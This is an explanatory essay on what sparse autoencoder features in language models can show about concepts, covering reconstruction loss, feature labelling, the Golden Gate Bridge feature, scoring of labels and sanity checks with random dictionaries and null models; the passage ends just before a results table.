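# What sparse autoencoder features can and cannot show about concepts in language models

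## Sparse autoencoder features and claims about concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into many units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a programming error or a flattering reply. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to neuroscientists of the 1990s, who broke natural images into sparse sets of basic signals and found that these resembled the activity of cells in the visual cortex.

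A feature that responds to texts about bridges does not by itself show that the model represents bridges, much less that it knows what a bridge is. How far these conclusions go beyond the observation depends on what an SAE computes and on what its users assume before they train one.

### Activations and two hypotheses about them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer of the model computes something from these lists and adds the result back to them. The numbers for one token at one place in the model are called the activations there. A list of $d$ numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions, and in large models $d$ is in the thousands.

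The separate numbers are hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Two hypotheses suggest where to look instead.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The distance that an activation vector reaches along the direction gives the strength of the concept in that text, and adding more of the direction shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. In its full form the hypothesis treats an activation vector $h$ as a weighted sum,

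$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its strength. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which models represent all concepts this way, from a weak version, on which they represent some. The strong version has run into counterexamples: language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no single direction captures a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since its defender can answer any counterexample by saying that this concept was not one of the "some".

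Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one place in it, one concept and one set of texts. They describe an experiment that shows why the choice of concept matters. Researchers took a model trained on records of the board game Othello and fitted linear probes to its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a direction in the activations. Probes for black against white stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time. In the same model, probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers.

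The superposition hypothesis adds that a model encodes many more concepts than it has dimensions. Directions at right angles do not interfere, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them. It has room for far more directions at almost right angles, and these interfere only slightly as long as few concepts are present at once. If models use such directions, each neuron takes part in many of them, which would explain why neurons respond to unrelated things. Superposition is not the only explanation, however. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which neurons respond to unrelated things even though the network has enough neurons for every concept.

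Both hypotheses are assumptions of the SAE method. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study that brought SAEs to a production model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) say that dictionary learning is the natural approach for someone who believes the hypotheses. SAEs belong to this older family of methods. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes the same conditional argument. The success of SAEs gives the weak linear hypothesis some support, and Barez and colleagues count it as such. But an SAE can only return directions. If it is trained on activations that lie on a circle, it will still return several directions rather than the circle itself.

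### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE works in two steps. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes an activation for every feature:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the features that remain active:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

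The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the thing the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. The full set of features is the dictionary, and it has many more entries than $x$ has numbers. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The squared term measures the error in the reconstructed vector. The sum penalises activity, so the SAE uses few features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct its input well without separating it into distinct features. Researchers usually also fix the length of every decoder direction at one, because training could otherwise shrink the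 activations and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the activation vector be $x = (3, 1, 2)$ and let the dictionary have four features. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same vectors, each encoder bias $b_i$ is $-0.2$, and the decoder bias is zero.

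| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 2.8 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 | 0 |
| D | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 | 0 |

Features A and B are active. The rebuilt vector is $2.8 \times (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 1.2, 1.6)$, which leaves an error of $(0.2, -0.2, 0.4)$. The squared error is 0.24. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.1 \times 4.8 = 0.48$, and the loss is 0.72.

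The error matters more in practice than it does here. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so the features may miss up to 35% of it. The language model computes with $x$, which includes the error.

The loss trains an SAE to reconstruct $x$ with few active features. Neither of its terms involves concepts or what the language model later does with $x$. Any match between the features and human concepts, or between the features and the model's own workings, therefore needs separate evidence.

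### From a feature to a label

Training gives each feature a number but no name. The most common way to name a feature is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a person or another language model what they have in common. Another method, based on outputs, compares the feature's decoder direction with the model's vocabulary and lists the words whose probability the direction would raise most directly. Shu and colleagues illustrate both methods with a feature that is strongly active on a passage about cooking and the structure of starch, and that promotes words including "food", "Foods", "consumer" and "products". This evidence narrows the choice of label but doesn't settle whether it should be "food", "food products" or "consumer goods". There is no known correct label to compare these with, because SAEs, as Shu and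 colleagues note, lack ground truth.

The naming procedure also omits texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature, because the person naming the feature reads only the passages on which it was most active.

Even a good label describes a feature of the SAE, which may not correspond to a model variable. A model variable is a quantity the language model itself computes with, whether or not any SAE feature matches it. A feature may match one model variable, blend two, capture part of one, or follow a pattern in the activations that no later layer uses. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both SAE features and model variables. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, so by their standard an SAE unit is only a candidate feature.

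A second confusion is between a state and what the state is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosophical terms "vehicle" and "content" for this distinction. The content of an internal state is what it represents, such as a bridge or a broken promise, and the vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries the content. A vehicle can have properties that its content lacks. The printed word "bridge" has six letters, unlike a bridge, and a decoder direction has a length and an angle to other directions, unlike a promise. A researcher who reports finding "the promise feature" has found a possible vehicle and guessed its content. Philosophical theories of representation differ on what would make the guess correct.

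Such guesses are hard to settle because the same evidence can fit several incompatible explanations, a problem called underdetermination. Suppose that in the toy dictionary A is labelled "promise" and B is labelled "politician". A single feature E, "campaign promise", with direction roughly (0.81, 0.35, 0.46) and activation 3.44, could replace both. It rebuilds exactly the same vector and lowers the penalty from 0.48 to 0.34. More text helps, since a text about a promise between friends will need A without B. But a dictionary containing A, B and E can handle those texts as well, and we cannot tell from the activations alone whether the model computes with two variables or three.

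Mathematicians study a version of this under the name identifiability. They ask whether training would recover the true set of sparse variables that produced the activations, if there is one, apart from the order and scale of the entries. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that in networks trained to classify, activations are a linear function of the variables behind the data, so sparse coding can extract those variables. This result requires demanding conditions: the variables must exist and be sparse, the mapping from them to the activations must lose no information, and the network must have reached the best solution to its training task. The paper itself calls the assumption that hidden variables generate the data somewhat controversial. Barez and colleagues add a difficulty specific to language models. The classical guarantees need directions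 that overlap little, but heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in these models because their concepts are so entangled.

### Five grades of claim

Suppose feature A, labeled "promise", came from a real model. A researcher could then make any of these five claims, listed from weakest to strongest.

- A detection claim: the feature's activation goes with the presence of the concept in the text. "Feature A is active on texts in which someone makes a promise."
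- An encoding claim: the model's activations carry information about the concept. "The activations at this layer carry information about whether someone has made a promise."
- A use claim: the model's ordinary computation depends on that information. "The model relies on this information when it works out how the story continues."
- A possession claim: the model has the concept, in a state that can be mistaken and that enters into inferences. "The model can wrongly take a forecast for a promise, and it then infers that the forecaster owes somebody something."
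- An understanding claim: the model connects the concept with others well enough to explain, infer and apply it in new cases. "The model can explain why a promise made at gunpoint does not bind, and can recognise a promise in a custom it has never met."

Showing that a feature detects a concept takes more than a page of striking examples. It requires measuring both specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Top-activating texts provide evidence only about specificity, and only at the highest activations. To measure sensitivity to promises, for example, a researcher needs a collection of promises chosen without looking at the feature. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure than specificity, partly because it is difficult to produce texts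 about a concept in an unbiased way.

The encoding claim then follows in a weak sense, because the encoder computes A only from the model's activations, which must therefore contain information about whatever A tracks. But that information may not be about the concept. Texts that contain promises also tend to contain "promise", "swear" and "I will", so a feature that tracks this vocabulary will detect promises well in ordinary text. Distinguishing the concept from the vocabulary requires cases where only one is present. "You'll have it by Friday" is a promise without the word, and "I promise you it was raining" has the word but isn't a promise. It also requires running the same analysis on a null model, a control in which the thing claimed cannot be present, because even a network that has learned nothing and merely passes its input along carries plenty of information about which words the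 input contained.

A model's activations can contain information that the model does not use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model from whose activations a probe could read parts of speech. When researchers removed the information the probe relied on, BERT's ability to predict words hardly suffered. Lee and colleagues distinguish more generally between the formation of a representation and its use, and complain that the literature often conflates the two. Showing that a model uses a feature requires intervening on the feature and observing the output. Researchers can ablate the feature, which removes its contribution, or steer the model by setting the feature's activation by hand or adding its direction. Templeton and colleagues accordingly treat a feature's influence on behaviour as a claim separate from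 its specificity. If steering a feature far past any level it reaches on normal text changes the output, this shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the model's ordinary computation depends on it. Ablation on normal text comes closer to testing that dependence.

A thermostat uses information about temperature, but hardly anyone would say it has the concept of temperature. Having a concept requires a state that can be wrong. Suppose feature A is active on a weather forecast, and ablating it changes how the model continues. The model may have mistaken a forecast for a promise. Or the label may be too narrow, and the state may be about any statement that commits a speaker to a future event, including forecasts, in which case the model has made no mistake. The evidence for detection, encoding and use may fit both readings. The model's later inferences could distinguish them,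 by showing whether it treats the forecaster as bound by the statement and as having let people down if the rain doesn't come. Williams and colleagues report a related requirement from the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that an information-carrying state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for beliefs in language models and allowed that a state can meet them to different degrees. It seems sensible to allow for degrees in having a concept too.

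A model could meet that standard for promises and still understand little about them. It might infer an obligation from every promise, and so go wrong when the promise was a joke or when the person it was made to has released the speaker. Evidence of understanding comes from how the model performs across many unfamiliar cases, including how it explains them and what consequences it draws from them. A single feature adds little to that evidence, but it may help show how a model handles such cases once behavioural tests have shown that it does.

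### Who makes the strong claims, and who doubts them

Researchers who work with features sometimes use the language of the higher grades. After steering a feature that responds to faulty code, Templeton and colleagues wrote that it was deeply connected to "the model's understanding of bugs in code". In the same paper, they are more cautious about features for lying and deception. They warn against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Researchers using related methods have made even bolder statements. In a 2023 study discussed by Williams and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether statements were true or false. They titled the paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying".

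*Causality is Key* argues that much interpretability research implies that a model has a concept when it has shown only that a probe predicts a label. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, because breaking a vast model into parts that people can follow brings in human categories and boundaries. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the method, advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true one.

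Williams and colleagues question whether there is a true dictionary to find. Biologists describe the same animal as organs, as cells and as molecules, and none of these descriptions has to be the correct one. If neural networks are similar, a coarse dictionary and a fine one can both be right, and they conflict only when someone claims that one of them gives the model's own and only variables. This view makes underdetermination somewhat less of a problem. It does not make every description equally good, because there is still a fact about whether a given feature plays a part in a given behaviour, whichever dictionary the feature came from.

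## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: naming from examples

The practice of naming a large model's features from the texts that activate them most dates to Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic published in May 2024 and reissued as a preprint in May 2026. Eight months before the first publication, the same team had found nameable features in a one-layer toy language model. The best-known feature from the Claude 3 Sonnet study is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", and there is better evidence for that label than for most feature labels.

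The team trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from a single point halfway through the model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token. The team called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves the largest with about 12 million working features, including the bridge feature.

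### The evidence for the label

The label came from the 20 texts on which the feature was most active. All five printed fragments contain the bridge's name. In one, a traveller hopes to reach the bridge before sunset, and in another, someone describes the park next to it.

To measure specificity, the team drew about 1,000 activations of the feature from the SAE's training text and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, score how well the label fitted each passage. The scale ran from 0, for a label unrelated to the passage, to 3, for one that cleanly identified the text on which the feature was active. Passages with strong activations fitted the label very well, but the fit got worse as activations weakened. The passages with weaker activations included some about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments.

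Two more checks used inputs unlike the texts on which the label was based. The feature was active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The team also took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In each of these sentences, the feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary.

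These checks are small but important, because the English fragments fit the words "Golden Gate Bridge" just as well as they fit the bridge. A Russian sentence does not contain those words, and a photograph need not contain any words. So the feature tracks something closer to the bridge than to its English name, which supports an encoding claim about the bridge as well as a detection claim. But the team chose the examples, and the opening of the bridge's encyclopedia article is an especially clear case. The checks do not show whether the feature is active on a passing mention in a novel, or on a description that never names the bridge.

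Templeton and colleagues offered the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check of sensitivity and left fuller testing to later work. They noted that unbiased texts are hard to produce, and that a feature may respond to something narrower than its label, in which case it often won't activate on texts chosen to match the label. They expected the second problem to get worse as features become more abstract.

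### How a perfect page of examples can mislead

An invented example shows how much a reader can miss by looking only at the top texts. Suppose a concept is present in 1 of every 100,000 tokens, and a feature is active on all of those tokens but also on 1 in 10,000 of the others. In ten million tokens, the counts would be roughly as follows.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 100 | 1,000 |
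| Feature silent | 0 | 9,998,900 |

Sensitivity is 100 out of 100. Specificity is 100 out of 1,100, or about 9%. The same figure follows from Bayes' rule, with $C$ for the concept and $A$ for an active feature:

$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)} \approx \frac{0.00001}{0.00001 + 0.0001} \approx 0.09.$$

The mistakes are rare per token, but the concept is ten times rarer. (In medicine "specificity" means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test clears. By that measure this feature would score 99.99%.)

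If the correct activations are the strong ones, the top 20 texts all contain the concept. A person who reads those texts finds no errors, but they cover only the top 2% of the feature's activations.

A second invented feature is active on only those 20 texts. Its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is 20%, the reverse of the first feature's problem. Its page of top examples is identical to the first feature's, so even a careful reader could not tell the two apart from that page.

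Specificity also depends on the text collection. In guidebooks where the concept appears in 1 of every 100 tokens, the first feature, with the same error rate, would be right about 99% of the times it fired. A specificity figure for a rare concept is close to meaningless unless readers know which text it was measured on, and most of the concepts that make a 34-million-feature dictionary interesting are rare.

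### Do the weak activations matter?

If most of a feature's activations are weak, a label taken from the strongest ones may misdescribe most of what the feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues listed several possible reasons why the bridge feature becomes less specific at weaker activations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present. The feature may respond strongly to central cases and weakly to related ones. The SAE may have separated its features badly, directions that are not quite at right angles may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong. The rubric scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but the right name depends on which is true. "Golden Gate Bridge" is correct if weak activations reflect low confidence, while something like "San Francisco landmarks, above all the bridge" may be better if the label is slightly wrong.

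"Scaling Monosemanticity" argues that very weak activations probably mean little, and that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. It adds that setting the weakest activations to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

This is partly right, because an activation of 10 contributes twenty times as much to the rebuilt vector as an activation of 0.5. If the invented feature has a value of 10 for each correct activation and 0.5 for each mistake, the correct ones supply 1,000 of a total of 1,500. Two thirds of the feature's total contribution then comes from texts that contain the concept, even though 91% of its activations are mistakes.

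But the reply changes the claim. It defends a label for the feature above some threshold, and the threshold then belongs in the label. It also appeals to effects on behaviour, and a later layer might well make use of many weak activations. Only an intervention on the weak ones could rule that out. (Steering the bridge feature to ten times its maximum did produce talk about the bridge, but that tests the strong end again.)

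Features differ in how interpretable they remain at weaker activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorts features into five groups by accuracy on its test of interpretability. In the best group, accuracy stays high from the strongest activations to the weakest, while in the others it drops more sharply. A label based on the strongest activations is safe for the best group, but those examples alone aren't enough to tell which group a feature is in. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for writing labels that stay valid across a broader range of activating texts.

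### Testing a label on something other than its source

Twenty texts about the Golden Gate Bridge are also about bridges, San Francisco and places that tourists visit. Whoever names the feature from these texts chooses one of the subjects they share. Checking the name against the same 20 texts is circular, because any subject they all share would fit.

Testing a label on new texts helps, provided they don't come from the same narrow source. If a researcher collects the 40 texts that activate the feature most strongly, writes a label from half of them and tests it on the other half, the test can show that the label fitted the first 20 by luck, but not that it fails on weak activations, because neither half contains any. The scoring by Claude 3 Opus was a better test because it covered the whole range of activation, but it used only passages on which the feature was active, so it didn't test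 sensitivity.

A stronger method is to look for texts that would prove the label wrong. Templeton and colleagues did this well with the feature for faulty code, which they first saw respond to a misspelt variable name in Python. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried errors in C and Scheme, and it was active there too. To check whether it responded to misspellings in general, they tried the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it was not active. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, which involve no misspelling. They concluded that the feature responds to a broad variety of errors in code, but noted that they had not shown that it covers all such errors. Because each test could have ruled out the final label, that label deserves more trust than one based only on a list of examples.

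Automating this is harder. The research group EleutherAI pointed out that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is precise. A random text will probably have nothing to do with bridges, so it fits neither "bridges" nor "Golden Gate Bridge" and can't show which label is more precise. EleutherAI instead took counterexamples from features with similar decoder directions. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) looked for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge would be a natural candidate. The paper found that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that these close counterexamples falsify them more effectively and expose biases in existing methods.

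Researchers can also test a label in the opposite direction, by having a language model write new texts from it and checking whether those texts activate the feature. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their labels, described one feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but texts written to that description did not activate it. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label fit the examples but failed to predict which new texts would activate the feature. This test can also miss part of what a feature responds to. In an example from EleutherAI, a model asked to write texts for a broad label might put "stop" after "don't" every time and never try "won't". *SAGE* (2025) treats a label as a hypothesis and has a software agent revise it over several rounds of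 such tests.

### Measuring what features miss

All of these tests examine a label and a feature together, so when the feature does not activate, the problem could be with either one. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed the label from the test. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked it for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the ten activated the feature.

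They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, which is excellent by the usual standard, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, even though these passages resembled the features' own examples. Twenty-three of those features were active on a fifth or fewer.

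Poor imitations by the language model are unlikely to explain most of the failures. The team mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate their features with real activating passages and unrelated ones, and asked people to judge them without knowing which was which. The judges called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

The 6% applies only to features that passed a filter. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped activating when their own examples were shortened, which removed up to 79% of the sample in the million-feature dictionaries. This filter might have removed a feature for one particular bridge. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, which weakens the hope that a larger dictionary will supply a reliable detector for every concept.

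### Scores for labels

Nobody can test millions of labels by hand, so a language model usually grades them. In simulation scoring, the grader reads the label and predicts the feature's activation on every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In fuzzing, the grader reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Most comparisons between SAEs now include these scores.

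A high score does not necessarily mean that the label helped produce it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had cut most of the activating passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Neuronpedia had not kept the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from its code. When he placed the marks on the negative passages at random, the rule's average fell to 0.880 and its lead over the language models was no longer reliable. But a rule that only counted the marks, ignoring their positions, had scored 0.969.

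The graders rarely followed the middle-token rule on the few items where it gives the wrong answer, so this is not evidence that they cheated. But we can learn little about a label from a score of 0.838 alone. Chen recommends printing each score beside the best score a rule can reach without the label, and repeating the test with the labels shuffled between features. On passages cut at random places, one commercial grader reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about the features, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained.

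The scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. Across two language models and four kinds of score, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but for three of the four kinds of score, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. A claim that a feature is "one of the most interpretable features in the dictionary" may therefore not hold for a second draw from the same texts. Rewording a label had little effect on simulation scores, which suggests that the grader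 responds to the label's meaning.

Even a stable score that beats every label-free rule would still need a comparison with a null model, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found random baselines competitive with trained SAEs on standard measures.

### From concept to feature and back

Finding the feature that best matches a concept is different from finding the concept that best describes a feature. For example, the smallest dictionary in the Claude 3 Sonnet study has a feature that responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone searching that dictionary for the bridge might choose this feature if it has no narrower one, but someone naming the feature from what it responds to would call it "tourist attractions".

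Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make this difference precise by treating concepts and features as sets. A concept is the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature is the set of inputs it is active on. Finding a feature for a concept means searching the features for one that matches the concept's set, while naming a feature means searching the concepts for one that matches the feature's set. In their example, three features cover every tiger, but one of them also covers every car. Searching for "tiger" therefore leads to that feature, but naming the feature gives "tiger or car".

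They measured how often the two searches disagree, using artificial data in which they knew the concepts. For each concept they picked the feature, or combination of features, that matched it best, and then asked which concept best described that choice. The measure of fit was the F1 score, which combines specificity $p$ and sensitivity $s$ as $2ps/(p+s)$ and is high only when both are. (The invented feature with 9% specificity and perfect sensitivity gets 0.17.)

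The answer depended on how well the SAE had isolated the concept. Some concepts were "parents", meaning that the features active on all their examples were also active on all examples of another concept. For parents, the second search led to a different concept in 83% of cases with one type of SAE and 80% with another. For "children", which lay inside another concept's region and contained no other concept, the rates were 2.5% and 4.8%.

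The match was also poor in a real language model. Zhang and colleagues took 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and looked for features that represent the first letter of a word. For each letter, they chose the narrowest feature that was active on 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to a "b" somewhere near the start. A rule for this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but reached an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so even a held-out test can overstate how well a label fits if its examples come from too small a pool. Spelling is a narrow subject, and a landmark with a distinctive name may be easier to isolate than a letter. But a researcher who starts with a list of concepts and picks the best feature for each will label a feature for every concept,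 including concepts that no feature fits.

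## Features found with random dictionaries and random networks

According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. She calls such a test severe. Picking the best feature for a concept is not a severe test, because some feature will always rank first, even if none of them represents the concept.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the features that match a model variable get a good score for their labels, and so do 90% of the features that match nothing. A good score then hardly helps distinguish the two groups. Researchers can estimate the rate for features that match nothing only from cases in which they know there is nothing to find, and null models provide such cases.

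### A dead salmon and an untrained language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts the best-known null model in brain research. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. This happened because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. If an analysis tests 50,000 places and each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, pure noise will produce about 50 false discoveries. Correcting for the number of tests removes most of them.

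*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a copy of BERT with random weights. It tests whether the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlate with whether each sentence is positive or negative. Several correlations pass the usual threshold for significance, although the network has learned nothing. Here too, correcting for the number of tests removes the result.

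A correction does not help when an effect is far above chance but no larger than a random network would produce. To find such cases, the paper compares linear probes on the ordinary BERT with the same probes on 100 copies that have fresh random weights. If $m$ of the $B$ random copies score at least as well as the real model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have concluded that every layer had learned something about sentiment.

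Trained models do pass some of these tests. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on random copies. In another experiment, probes on the small language model Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts with, already accounted for about 45% of the variance. Adding random layers on top reduced this to about 38%, while the model's own last layers did significantly better than the random ones.

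The comparison measures what training added. A layer can fail it and still contain the information, because random layers preserve much of what is in the embeddings. The paper distinguishes four kinds of error, one of which is treating a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it. Other null models, such as shuffled labels or a half-trained network, support other comparisons, and the paper recommends that researchers report which null model they used.

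### Accurate reconstruction from the wrong directions

A null model can replace either the SAE's dictionary or the underlying language model with a random one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the dictionary in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after first testing SAEs on artificial data where they knew the right answer.

They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, to play the part of model variables, and built each artificial activation vector as a sparse sum of them:

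$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction, $c_i$ is its strength, and $b_i$ is 1 if the direction is present and 0 if it is absent. About 20 directions were present in each vector. The SAEs had the correct number of features, 3,200, and a target of 20 active ones. Researchers don't know either number for a real model. The main measure of recovery was the cosine between each true direction and the closest decoder direction. A cosine of 1 means the two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles.

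In the simpler version of the data, all directions were equally common. Three types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) accounted for about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any feature. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions, which shows that the data contained enough information to find them.

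The second version made some directions far more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. All four types accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on the number of active features, which leaves training less room to find an alternative dictionary.

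The percentages may not carry over to language models. The directions in the artificial data occur independently, unlike concepts in text. The space is also more crowded than a language model's, even though its ratio of 32 directions per dimension matches common practice. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in size, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, where they interfere less. The experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well with mostly wrong directions, even when the data contains right ones. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where controls with random parts also came close to a trained TopK SAE.

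### Three dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the right directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built controls that could not fully learn them. Each control started as an ordinary SAE and was trained on the same text, but with a restriction.

- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
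- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine what activates a feature stay random. The SAE still learns the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. After every training step, the procedure pushes any direction that has gone too far back to the limit. The encoder learns freely.

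The team tried the third control because they noticed that an ordinary SAE already accounted for 80% of the variance a twentieth of the way through training, even though most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. By the end of training, it accounted for 86%.

They trained these controls and full SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, and on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features. Besides measuring reconstruction, they used three tests whose results other researchers had treated as evidence of meaningful features.

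To test interpretability, the paper used GPT-4o-mini to label each feature from up to 15 of the texts that most activated it. A second copy then used the label to predict which of 100 other texts, half of which activated the feature, were the activating ones. The trained BatchTopK SAE scored an average of 0.90 over 200 features, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.87 in the paper's headline comparison (0.88 in its detailed results). Features from the controls had labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

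For sparse probing, the team picked the single feature whose activation differed most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment or a particular programming language, and measured how well it predicted the property. Random guessing scores 0.5.

The causal editing test replaced some of the feature activations on "Paris" in a sentence about the city with those from "Tokyo", using a learned selection of features. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts unchanged, such as that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at preserving the other facts.

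The results for the BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 features active at a time, were as follows.

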